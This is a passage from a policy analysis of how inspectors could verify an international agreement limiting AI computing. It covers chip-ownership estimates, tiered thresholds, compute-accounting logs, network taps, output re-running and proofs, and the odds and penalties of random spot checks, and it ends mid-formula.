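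Counting chips by renter identifies who decides what the chips do, which matters when measuring the largest block under one actor's control. But no single supplier sees all of a renter's capacity. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. Renters' totals also change with each contract, and a renter can open accounts under several names.

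Placing the main duty on the operator avoids most of these difficulties, but the same chips can have two operators. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and sublets it to its own customers, so both companies might count it, or each might leave it to the other. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids double counting by attributing chips to an owner or operator and not again to tenants. A regime could do the same for its thresholds and also require operators to name their largest tenants, so that inspectors could total what each tenant rents across the market.

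Some inference would still be hard to assign to one company. When a business uses an Anthropic model through a cloud partner, Anthropic pays for the chips but may not be able to redirect them to other work. Epoch AI estimates that decisions about such cases could change its totals for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%. That would rarely move a company of their size into another tier, but it could leave a large gap in an account meant to cover every chip.

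### Who has the chips

By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%.

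There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from reported revenue and typical prices, and then divides them among buyers. Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign because nearly all of them stay with the company that designed them. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. It checks the results against the customers' capital spending and adjusts for the discounts that large buyers probably get. It then runs the model many times with different inputs to produce a range.

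The 71% is a share of chips sold, some of which had not yet been installed. Sales had reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but if installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running. The share also depends on the method and date of the estimate, and another summary by Epoch AI puts it at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. It is also uncertain whether concentration is still rising, because Nvidia said that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026. The worst limitation for a tiered regime is that Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the owners outside the largest groups. Those owners include most of the companies that would make up the middle and bottom tiers.

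AI chip use is less concentrated than ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates five leading developers' chip use for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | H100e used (median estimate) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
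| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the 16 million that were probably running. The rest handled work such as recommending posts and advertisements, running open-weight models and serving smaller developers. Monitoring only the leading AI labs would miss most of the world's capacity, while monitoring the five largest owners would cover about 70% of it.

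Both sets of estimates stop at the end of 2025, and the stock has grown considerably since. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's July 2026 count of more than 60 very large AI data centres in operation or under construction. Together they represent about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of deployed compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom, which manufactures Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The July figures also suggest that inspectors could visit every very large data centre and still miss most of the chips, many of which belong to the same few companies but sit in smaller buildings.

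### The coverage curve

A coverage curve shows how much capacity inspectors would reach by starting with the largest provider and working down. If provider *i* has capacity *c<sub>i</sub>* and the world total is *C*, then coverage after *n* providers is

(*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> + … + *c<sub>n</sub>*) / *C*.

The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens because the providers are ordered from largest to smallest. The first few points come from Epoch AI's ownership estimates, with the total rounded to 20 million H100 equivalents.

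| Owners covered | Cumulative share at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | About 25% |
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle | 71% |
| The same five and CoreWeave (0.85 million H100e) | 75% |
| The same six and xAI (0.55 million H100e) | 78% |

After that, there is little data. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e for training, which would add 0.6 percentage points. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 companies of its kind in the United States and Europe combined. If that refers to computing capacity, those 15 average fewer than 57,000 H100e each. Epoch AI says only that there are "at least dozens" of such companies, and it doesn't divide China's 5% among owners.

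The curve also shows how much coverage a lower threshold can add. Once inspectors have covered every provider above a threshold *T*, the next one can add at most *T*/*C* to the share of capacity covered. If the world total *C* is 20 million H100e, that is 0.25 percentage points at a threshold of 50,000 H100e and 0.0025 points at a threshold of 500. However, the curve includes only known providers. A hidden data centre with 100,000 H100e would rank near the top, but inspectors working down the list would miss it.

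### An invented example

Suppose the world has 20 million H100e, about as many as companies had bought by the end of 2025. The upper threshold is 50,000 H100e and the lower one is 500, instead of the 10,000 and 100 used earlier to illustrate each tier's duties. The numbers of providers are invented.

| Tier | Providers | Total capacity | Share of world total | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
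| Above 50,000 H100e | 25 | 17 million H100e | 85% | 680,000 H100e |
| 500 to 50,000 H100e | 600 | 2.4 million H100e | 12% | 4,000 H100e |
| Below 500 H100e (the tail) | Unknown | 0.6 million H100e | 3% | Unknown |

The top tier is consistent with Epoch AI's published data. The seven largest owners Epoch AI names have about 15.6 million H100e, which leaves 1.4 million for the other 18 providers, an average of about 78,000 each. There is less evidence for the two lower tiers.

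The first 25 providers bring coverage to 85%, and another 600 bring it to 97%. To cover the last 3%, the parties would have to lower the threshold below 500 H100e, and the extra inspection work would depend on how the remaining 0.6 million H100e are divided among sites. If about 1,200 sites held nearly 500 each, lowering the threshold to 400 would bring them all in, and the hundred inspection teams imagined earlier, which make 4,500 visits a year in total, could visit every new site in about fourteen weeks.

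The same capacity could also consist of 37,500 sites with 16 H100e each, the size that Scher and colleagues would exempt. Lowering the threshold to 400 would then achieve nothing. The parties would have to lower it to 16, and the same teams would need more than eight years to visit every site once. Before lowering the threshold, governments would therefore need to know roughly how large the sites in the tail are, as well as their total capacity.

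Lowering the upper threshold would be cheaper. If the parties halved it to 25,000 H100e, at most 85 more providers would have to account for all their chips, because the middle tier has only 2.4 million H100e in total and its smaller hosts hold some of that. This might be worthwhile because a host just below 50,000 H100e could otherwise run about a million agents, at 20 per H100e, and face only spot checks.

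These thresholds wouldn't suit every agreement. An operator just below 500 H100e could run about 10,000 agents without declaring anything. It could also complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over three weeks at 8-bit precision, so the lower threshold would be useless for enforcing the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. That threshold makes more sense for an agreement on the large-scale use of AI, in which 10,000 agents might be tolerable but a million would not.

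### Keeping thresholds up to date

The world's stock of chips is growing so quickly that fixed thresholds would soon cover many more companies. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a host with 200 H100e that kept pace with the market would pass 500 in about nine months. Newer chips also pack more capacity into less space. A rack of 72 GB200s counts as about 182 H100e, so a company with three racks would be in the middle tier.

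Governments could raise both thresholds in line with the world's stock, which would keep the number of monitored providers roughly steady. But after one year an operator could have 1,650 H100e without declaring them, enough to run about 33,000 agents, probably on a better model. Thresholds that rise this way therefore suit a relative tolerance better than an absolute one.

The two thresholds don't have to move together. The upper one mainly determines where inspectors spend most of their effort, so it could rise with the world's stock of AI chips as long as spot checks in the middle tier were reliable. The lower one sets how much computing power an operator may run without telling anyone, and there is a good case for holding it at 500 H100e or reducing it as models improve. The middle tier would then grow every year, and governments would have to pay for more inspectors or check each host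 less often.

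## Accounting for the largest providers in full

Small percentage errors matter most in the accounts of the largest providers. In the invented example with 20 million H100e, the 25 providers above the upper threshold have 17 million. If 1% of their computing went to uses their accounts don't show, that would equal 170,000 H100e running all year. At 6%, it would equal about 1 million, more than the 600,000 in the whole tail.

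| Error in the accounts | Hidden across all 25 providers | Hidden at a provider of average size | Agents that provider could run on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170,000 H100e | 6,800 H100e | 136,000 |
| 3.5% | About 600,000 H100e, the size of the tail | 24,000 H100e | 480,000 |
| 6% | 1.02 million H100e | 41,000 H100e | 820,000 |

The last column uses the earlier rough figure of 20 agents per H100e. Many unrelated operators hold the tail's capacity, whereas the 41,000 H100e hidden at one large provider would be under the control of a single management team.

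### Registering chips and logging their hours

The register of chips fixes the total that a provider has to explain:

registered chips × hours in the period = logged work + idle time + unexplained hours.

Over two weeks, a provider with 200,000 H100e must account for 67.2 million chip-hours. Inspectors can test the register by counting chips on site and comparing serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. They need to do this separately because the equation still balances if the register omits a building, and even a flawless log wouldn't reveal the omission. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, accordingly treats the search for hidden computing as a separate part of the audit, much as Baker and colleagues do for treaties.

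The most detailed public proposal for such a log comes from Dean and Larsen, who want AI companies to slow down by shifting computing away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would keep a database of all the GPU-hours it uses. Each entry would give the chip type, the time window, and details that depend on the kind of work.

| Workload | Whom the entry identifies | Other details |
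|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; links to the jobs and agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, tokens, whether the text feeds into training |
| Inference for the company's own use | The access key | The same, plus links to any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, tokens, link to the work it monitors |

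Inference entries would also include a transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the company from keeping one. The links are included because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. An auditor could use the links to trace a training run back to the agent that launched it.

### Classifying the work

The company would next convert its hours into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose, using AI classifiers and staff. Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on what models can do, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that this category is hard to define crisply and has many edge cases. The shares below are their illustration of a company that isn't holding back. The chip-hours apply those shares to a developer with 200,000 H100e.

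| Category | Share | Chip-hours in a fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 43.0 million |
| Serving customers | 19% | 12.8 million |
| Idle | 7% | 4.7 million |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 2.7 million |
| Other research and development | 4% | 2.7 million |
| Serving customers, with the text later used in training | 2% | 1.3 million |

An agreement on inference would need different categories, because this breakdown has no line for the company's own inference. The proposal divides that inference between capabilities and safety work according to its purpose. A company that secretly used a million agents for itself would run them as internal inference. The log already records the model and the user, so the company could instead total its hours by model and by internal or external use. Lifland points out that even a rule delaying internal use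 of a new model would require auditors to tell internal work from external work and to confirm that no internal job runs the restricted model.

The categories also affect how companies behave. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) covers how to count the computing behind a model in a way that limits gaming without discouraging companies from managing risks. If misuse classifiers counted towards a limit, for instance, a company could make room for other work by monitoring its customers less. Dean and Larsen avoid this by giving the classifiers their own category.

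Idle time needs evidence too. It covers spare machines, breakdowns and new racks that haven't started work. At 7%, it is larger than the 6% error in the first table. If all 25 large providers reported 7% idle time, their idle chips would total about 1.2 million H100e.

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish the results every two weeks, after a third-party auditor has verified them. Each report would describe the method, estimate the error rate and list discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that aren't capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing they used. They want companies to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires and moving later to financial filings or a dedicated regulation.

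### Comparing the log with other records

Auditors need evidence other than the company's own records, and electricity use is the obvious candidate. At the ratio Epoch AI estimated for the Abilene data centre, 200,000 H100e need about 230 megawatts for the computing equipment, so 1% of the chips account for 2.3 megawatts. A gap that small would be hard to detect with a meter on the whole building, because the reading also includes cooling and other overheads. It would be easier to detect with meters on the computing equipment alone. Auditors could use those meters to confirm that chips recorded as idle were idle, but not to learn much about what the busy ones were doing.

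Finer measurements may reveal more. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a GPU matches the work its operator has declared. The method relies on reference measurements, and the paper covers cases where these are incomplete or corrupt. It also examines how stable the check is over time and how often it raises an alarm. With 200,000 chips under observation, even a low rate of false alarms would give inspectors many cases to investigate.

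A second comparison uses bills. If a developer rents its chips, the hours on its cloud suppliers' invoices should match the hours in its own log. The bills it sends to customers are less useful because they don't cover its internal work.

Auditors could also compare chip-hours with tokens produced. By the earlier estimate, one H100e produces about 1,000 tokens per second at 20% utilisation, so the 12.8 million chip-hours spent on customers should yield about 46 trillion tokens. If the log shows only 23 trillion, either the chips ran at 10% utilisation or half the hours were used for something else. Utilisation varies a lot, so a mismatch would justify further questions but wouldn't prove a violation.

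### Committing to records in advance

A provider might still rewrite its log once it knew what inspectors wanted to see. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a way to prevent this without handing over the records. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can practically work back from the code to the data. The procedure has five steps:

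1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the data centre's cables and calculate hashes of it.
2. The inspector receives the signed hashes and nothing else. The provider keeps the traffic itself.
3. The provider files a manifest stating which hashes correspond to which jobs, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random, and the provider has to produce the matching data.
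5. The data goes into a sealed computing facility on the provider's site. The facility checks it against the hashes and the rules, and releases only a result in a format both sides agreed beforehand.

The provider commits to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose. If it can't produce matching data, the inspector knows that something is wrong, but the cause could be a hardware fault that corrupted a hash rather than cheating. According to the draft, the system would screen millions of jobs a day. If it screened 5 million and one in 100,000 raised a false alarm, there would be 50 false alarms daily. The two governments would therefore need an agreed procedure for investigating each mismatch until they could attribute it to error or malice.

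Random selection keeps the number of checks manageable. If false entries make up 1% of the chip-hours, an inspector who draws 300 entries at random, weighted by chip-hours, has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false entry. The inspector could also examine all the biggest jobs, as AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests for limits on automated AI research.

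*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a device for the first two steps. It sits where the data centre connects to the outside world and is designed to work at sites with 100,000 chips or more. Rival governments are unlikely to trust the same processor, so the design doesn't require them to. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical cables, and the provider can use its share to confirm that the inspector receives correct hashes and no other information. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

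The provider would have to store everything the device hashes. Chatbots often send each token in its own message, with about 200 bytes of packaging. For 46 trillion tokens, that comes to roughly 9 petabytes a fortnight. Even at an assumed $50 a terabyte, a year's storage would cost about $12 million, or 0.2% of the roughly $6 billion the chips would have cost at 2025 prices. The working draft estimates that the whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable.

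A tap at the boundary is meant to keep the results of undeclared work from leaving the building unnoticed. This works only if guards and sensors ensure there is no other way out. The tap doesn't directly stop the work itself, and it provides no information about chips at undeclared sites.

The two proposals differ on how much detail inspectors need. Dean and Larsen mainly want reliable totals, because a cap on research is a cap on a total. The working draft argues that totals are too coarse for rules such as "run only approved models" or "do not use AI for covert influence campaigns", and calls for evidence that can identify every individual computation. An inference agreement should probably follow the draft if it bans particular models or uses, and Dean and Larsen if it limits only the amount of computing.

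### Re-running sampled outputs

After picking a declared inference job, an inspector would naturally check it by running it again and comparing the answers, but these often differ. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests are running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time.

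Their method tolerates small differences. A language model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*. To vary its answers, the software adds random noise *g<sub>i</sub>*, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

*z<sub>i</sub>* = *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* + *T* × *g<sub>i</sub>*.

The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the inspector use the same seed, they get the same noise, and only rounding can make an honest provider's tokens differ from the inspector's. For each token, the inspector calculates the gap between the highest total and the total for the provider's token. The gap is zero when both chose the same token. The inspector averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the range that an honest provider's hardware produces.

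In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They also tested whether the method could catch a substitution, using a version of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, which is cheaper to run. After 300 tokens, the test separated this version from the genuine model almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Subtler changes are harder to spot. With one model, differences between two types of Nvidia chip partly masked a small change in sampling temperature.

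The method requires no extra computing from the provider. The inspector can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as writing it token by token. Re-running one answer in a thousand would therefore take roughly 0.02% to 0.03% of the computing that produced the answers. But the inspector's computer needs the model's weights, so the inspector would have to test a secret model in a sealed facility like the one in the working draft.

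Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that problem. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then proves mathematically that those weights produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. Until recently, this was too slow to be practical. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a fairly small model would take 18 days, after 23 days of preparation.

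In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released a much faster prototype, FlashProve. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single H100 produces proofs for a model with 400 billion weights at about 110 tokens per second. Proving a thousand tokens takes about nine seconds, compared with 14.3 hours in the only earlier proof of the same model.

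| | Re-running with a shared seed | Proof with FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for the provider | None | 70 to 95 times the GPU time of the original answer |
| Work for the inspector | One fast pass through the text | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor per 1,024-token request |
| Does the inspector's computer need the weights? | Yes | No |
| Strength of the evidence | Statistical | Mathematical, if the software follows the protocol correctly |

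Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the cost of inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as a possible use for such proofs. The software isn't ready for a treaty yet. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and that the team doesn't promise all three agree.

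With either method, inspectors can establish that a declared model produced a declared answer, but not whether the customer had a permitted purpose or what the chips did in the hours between sampled jobs. For those hours, they still depend on the taps, the meters and the register.

### What a cloud company knows about its tenants

Many of the largest providers rent out much of their capacity. A cloud company knows who pays, which machines each customer uses and for how long, and it can measure the machines' electricity use and network traffic. If a customer uses a model that the cloud company serves, the company also knows which model it is and how many tokens the customer uses. But if a customer rents whole machines and runs its own software, the company generally doesn't know which model is running or why, and encryption may prevent it from finding out.

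Suppose that in one fortnight the cloud company with 200,000 H100e rents 40 million of its 67.2 million chip-hours to one AI developer and 20 million to several thousand small customers. It uses the remaining 7.2 million itself or leaves them idle. The developer is large enough to keep its own log, so inspectors can check that the two companies report the same total and then examine the developer's records. For the small customers, the cloud company can state only who they are and how much they used, so the account would cover every chip-hour but not show what these customers used theirs for. Their 20 million chip-hours equal about 60,000 H100e running continuously, or 30% of the company's capacity.

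Network taps would help only if the tenants cooperated. Where traffic is encrypted from end to end, Cankaya and colleagues' device hashes the encrypted version, and someone, often the tenant, would have to keep the keys so that inspectors can check it later. An agreement could oblige every tenant to keep its keys and records, but a firm that rents eight chips would then have duties that it would not have if it bought them. It would be more consistent to ask small tenants only for their identity and a general description of their work, and to count their hours as unverified.

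Customer-identification duties resemble the rules that make banks check who their clients are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, including the people who ultimately own an account. The US limits on renting chips to Chinese entities depend on the same information. Verified names would make each tenant's total across the market more reliable and let inspectors know whom to ask about it, though they wouldn't show what the customer's chips are doing.

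A cloud company's limited view can still be useful. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist start from realistic assumptions about cloud companies' capabilities and derive a method for detecting developers who split up their work to avoid regulation.

### How large the error might be

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed system. They also say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any given detail.

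Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the agreement. Dean and Larsen discuss capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computing. If the error is a share of all computing, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is two-fifths more than the cap allows. That would still be a large reduction from the 66% in their illustration. For an agreement meant to keep any one actor from secretly running hundreds of thousands of agents, 6% is too much, as the 820,000 agents in the first table show.

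Honest mistakes would partly cancel out across providers. If 25 providers of equal size made independent errors of around 6%, the error in their combined total would be about 1.2%. Deliberate misreporting doesn't cancel, because providers that cheat all have a reason to misreport in the same direction. Inspectors should therefore watch whether a provider's unexplained hours change direction from one fortnight to the next or always fall on the same side.

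### Secrets, privacy and unfinished tools

Companies will object that the accounts expose trade secrets. The log that Dean and Larsen propose lists code and datasets, and a rival could learn a lot from a list of a company's experiments. The working draft addresses this by keeping confidential data inside the monitored site, and FlashProve does so by proving which model ran without revealing its weights. These protections work better for inference than for research. A verifier can confirm that a job ran an approved model without understanding how the model works, but a person or a classifier has to examine an experiment to decide whether it improves capabilities. An agreement confined to inference could therefore require less disclosure than Dean and Larsen propose.

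Users have a stronger complaint, since they never signed the agreement. Dean and Larsen exclude the transcripts of customers who have paid not to have their data kept, which leaves auditors with the model, the access key and the token count. Under the network-tap design, no inspector reads the conversations, but the provider has to store them and software in the sealed facility examines a sample. That may not reassure people who confide in a chatbot. If the agreement restricts only which models may run, the software could check the model's identity without judging what users wrote, but it would have to look at the content to check for banned uses.

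Sources disagree more about whether the tools are ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks they aren't, and that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres. AI Frontiers takes the opposite view. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* falls in between, estimating that such technical measures, including re-running outputs, might take around a year to implement.

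People disagree about this partly because they have different tools in mind. Registers, logs, invoices, electricity meters and human auditors all exist, so governments could start with those and add taps and proofs as engineers finish them. Until then, the error in the largest providers' accounts could well exceed Dean and Larsen's figure of 6%, because that figure assumes measures beyond the basic log and audit.

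## Declarations and random spot checks for mid-sized hosts

In the invented example, the middle tier has 600 hosts with an average of 4,000 H100e each. One such host could run about 80,000 agents, which is too many to ignore. But the whole tier has only 12% of the world's capacity, and fitting network taps and auditing fortnightly accounts at 600 companies would be a lot of work for that share. Under the regime, each host therefore files an annual declaration, and inspectors test a random sample of the declarations on site.

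### What a host declares

Inspectors can do little to verify a declared figure unless they can compare it with a record someone else keeps. A good declaration would therefore cover things that suppliers, customers and public authorities also record.

| The host declares | Inspectors compare it with |
|---|---|
| Type, serial number and address of every chip | A count on site, manufacturers' sales records |
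| Owners, affiliates and lenders | Company registers, loan documents |
| Largest customers and how much each rents | Contracts, invoices, the customers' own records |
| Models it serves and broad kinds of work | Logs, a sample of outputs |
| Electricity used during the year | The utility's bills |
| Chips bought, sold, moved or scrapped | Customs papers, bank payments |

Wasil and colleagues point out that governments can gather energy, customs and financial data without the suspected country's permission. A region that imports far more chips than its declared sites need would stand out, and banks could flag large purchases of AI hardware. Each method has a workaround, since a violator can buy through shell companies, use older or locally made chips, or disguise its electricity use, but doing all of these at once is harder.

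Inspectors can make many of the comparisons remotely. Take the regional host with 2,000 H100e from the earlier example, and suppose that all its chips are H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply about 690 H100s per megawatt, so the host's chips need 2.9 megawatts, or 3.8 with an extra 30% for cooling and other overheads. Running at full power all year, they would use about 33 gigawatt-hours. If the utility billed the host for 45 gigawatt-hours, the extra 12 could come from ordinary servers or from roughly 700 undeclared H100s, and the host would have to explain which.

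The serial numbers are probably the most valuable part of a declaration. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. If a manufacturer's records list a chip that no one has declared, inspectors can start with its last known buyer.

### Testing the declaration on site

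A visit shows only what is running at that moment. A host can stop a prohibited job, load a permitted model within minutes and switch back when the inspectors have gone. Arriving at short notice helps inspectors count chips, because moving servers takes longer than switching software, but it doesn't help them find out what the chips did last month. Wasil and colleagues think inspections could probably detect unauthorised training runs only if the chips keep activity logs.

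Hosts would therefore have to keep records that they can't secretly alter afterwards, for instance by sending the inspectorate a hash of each day's log. The hash would reveal later changes, but a dishonest host could still write a false entry before sending it. Inspectors could sample entries from the whole year, as they would at the largest providers, and trace each one to a contract, an invoice and a customer. False entries may still be hard to recognise, especially if the customer is colluding with the host.

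Staff may know more than the paperwork shows. *Mechanisms* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a determined violator might stop employees from contacting inspectors. They also describe an American programme that pays securities-fraud informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. A similar reward could appeal to an engineer at a mid-sized host, where a few people probably know what every rack is doing.

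At the end of the visit, the inspectors must decide whether the hours they couldn't verify amount to a violation. The host with 2,000 H100e has about 17.5 million chip-hours a year. If the inspectors verify 95% of them, the rest equal 100 H100e running all year, or about 2,000 agents. That gap would probably be acceptable under an agreement on the mass deployment of AI, but not under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because 100 chip-years is about three times what a prohibited training run needs.

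### The chance of finding a violator

Suppose that *v* of *N* hosts are violating the agreement and inspectors visit *n* hosts, chosen at random without repeats. The number of possible selections is C(*N*, *n*), the number of ways to choose *n* things from *N*. The selections that miss every violator come entirely from the *N* − *v* honest hosts, so there are C(*N* − *v*, *n*) of them. The chance of visiting at least one violator is therefore

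1 − C(*N* − *v*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

With one violator, this reduces to *n*/*N*. If inspectors visit 60 of 600 hosts a year, they have a 10% chance of reaching the violator. Over five years, with a new random sample each year, the chance is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

Inspectors will also miss some violations at the hosts they visit. If each inspection finds a violation with probability *q*, the chance of catching at least one violator in a year is approximately

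1 − (1 − *q* × *n*/*N*)<sup>*v*</sup>.

| Violators among the 600 hosts | Chance of catching at least one if inspections are perfect | Chance if each inspection finds 80% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| One, over one year | 10% | 8% |
| One, over five years | 41% | 34% |
| Ten, over one year | 65% | 57% |
| Ten, over five years | More than 99% | About 98% |

The figures for ten violators are less reassuring than they look, because they give the chance of catching at least one of the ten. On average, a year of perfect inspections would catch only one. That would be enough if all ten belonged to one scheme and the first discovery led to the others, but if they were unrelated, inspectors would still have to find the other nine.

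Delay is a more serious problem. A lone violator with a 10% chance of detection each year would operate for ten years on average before inspectors caught it. With 4,000 H100e running 20 agents each, it could complete 800,000 agent-years of work in that time. Random visits at this rate may still deter violations, but they are a poor way to interrupt them.

A year in which inspectors found no violations would also be weak evidence of compliance. If each inspection had an 80% chance of catching a violator, inspectors who visited 60 hosts and found nothing could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 35 violators.

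### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a violation is worth *G* to a host that gets away with it and costs *L* if inspectors find it. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating loses money on average when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *G*.

At *p* = 0.1, the loss has to be more than nine times the gain. If inspections find only 80% of violations, *p* falls to 0.08 and the loss has to be more than 11.5 times the gain.

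This assumes that a host loses the gain once inspectors find the violation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes a stricter condition from cryptographers' work on "covert adversaries", who cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. It requires the probability of detection times the penalty to exceed the whole gain, which raises the multiple from nine to ten. This condition suits AI better because a host may already have sold the results or sent them abroad by the time inspectors arrive.

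Confiscating the chips would be a substantial penalty, since 4,000 H100s cost about $125 million at 2025 prices. Under the first condition, the threat of losing them would deter a host that stood to gain less than roughly $14 million. A host that leases its chips has less to lose, and a start-up close to bankruptcy might have almost nothing to lose. For these companies, the agreement would have to include penalties for directors or owners.

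Raising the probability of detection is often easier than raising the penalty. If desk checks caught 20% of violators and perfect visits independently caught 10%, the combined probability would be 28%. The loss would then need to be only 2.6 times the gain.

Spot checks and fines won't deter a host if the government that is supposed to punish it has secretly asked it to cheat, because that government could compensate it for any fine. Deterrence then depends on what the government itself could lose, perhaps through sanctions or the collapse of the agreement, and nobody can reliably estimate that loss in advance.

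### Choosing which hosts to visit

So far, every host has had the same chance of a visit. This approach is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it treats a host with 600 H100e like one with 40,000. Inspectors could instead weight the random selection by size or by signs of risk.

To compare these rules, suppose the tier consists of 100 larger hosts with 14,000 H100e each and 500 smaller ones with 2,000 each, for the same total of 2.4 million. Inspectors still make 60 visits a year. For the risk-weighted draw, they flag 60 suspicious hosts and spend half their visits on them.

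| Rule | Larger host | Smaller host | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | Most visits go to hosts with little capacity |
| Weighted by size | 35% | 5% | Smaller hosts have little to fear |
| Weighted by risk | 50% if flagged, 5.6% if not | The same | A violator may learn how to avoid a flag |

Weighting the draw by size raises the share of the tier's capacity that inspectors can expect to reach in a year from 10% to 22.5%. It also removes a reason to concentrate violations in large hosts. An actor who wants 14,000 H100e for a secret project could use one larger host or seven smaller ones. Under a uniform draw, inspectors have a 10% chance of visiting the larger host and a 52% chance of visiting at least one of the seven smaller ones. Weighting by size changes those chances to 35% and 30%.

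Risk-weighting improves on a uniform draw only if violators are more likely than other hosts to be flagged. If half of all violators are flagged, a violator's average chance of being visited rises to about 28%. If violators are flagged at the same rate as other hosts, the chance is 10%, the same as under the uniform draw. A violator who knows the criteria and avoids them has only a 5.6% chance of being visited. Inspectors should therefore keep some of the criteria secret and reserve part of the budget for purely random visits.

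A sensible compromise would weight the draw by size, give every host a minimum chance of selection, and reserve perhaps a quarter of the visits for suspicious cases. Some hosts should also receive a second visit in the same year, because otherwise a host inspected in January would know it was safe until the next January.

### Stricter scrutiny for past violators

A host's compliance record is one obvious sign of risk. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), the economist Winston Harrington built a model around compliance records to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules even though regulators rarely inspected them or imposed large fines.

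In the model, regulators keep two lists. They inspect firms on the ordinary list rarely and punish them lightly. A firm that fails an inspection moves to a strict list, with more inspections and higher fines, and can return to the ordinary list after inspectors find it in compliance. A firm on the strict list therefore has two reasons to comply: to avoid the fine, and to get back to the ordinary list, where life is easier. It will comply if

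*S* < *p* × (*F* + *u* × *W*),

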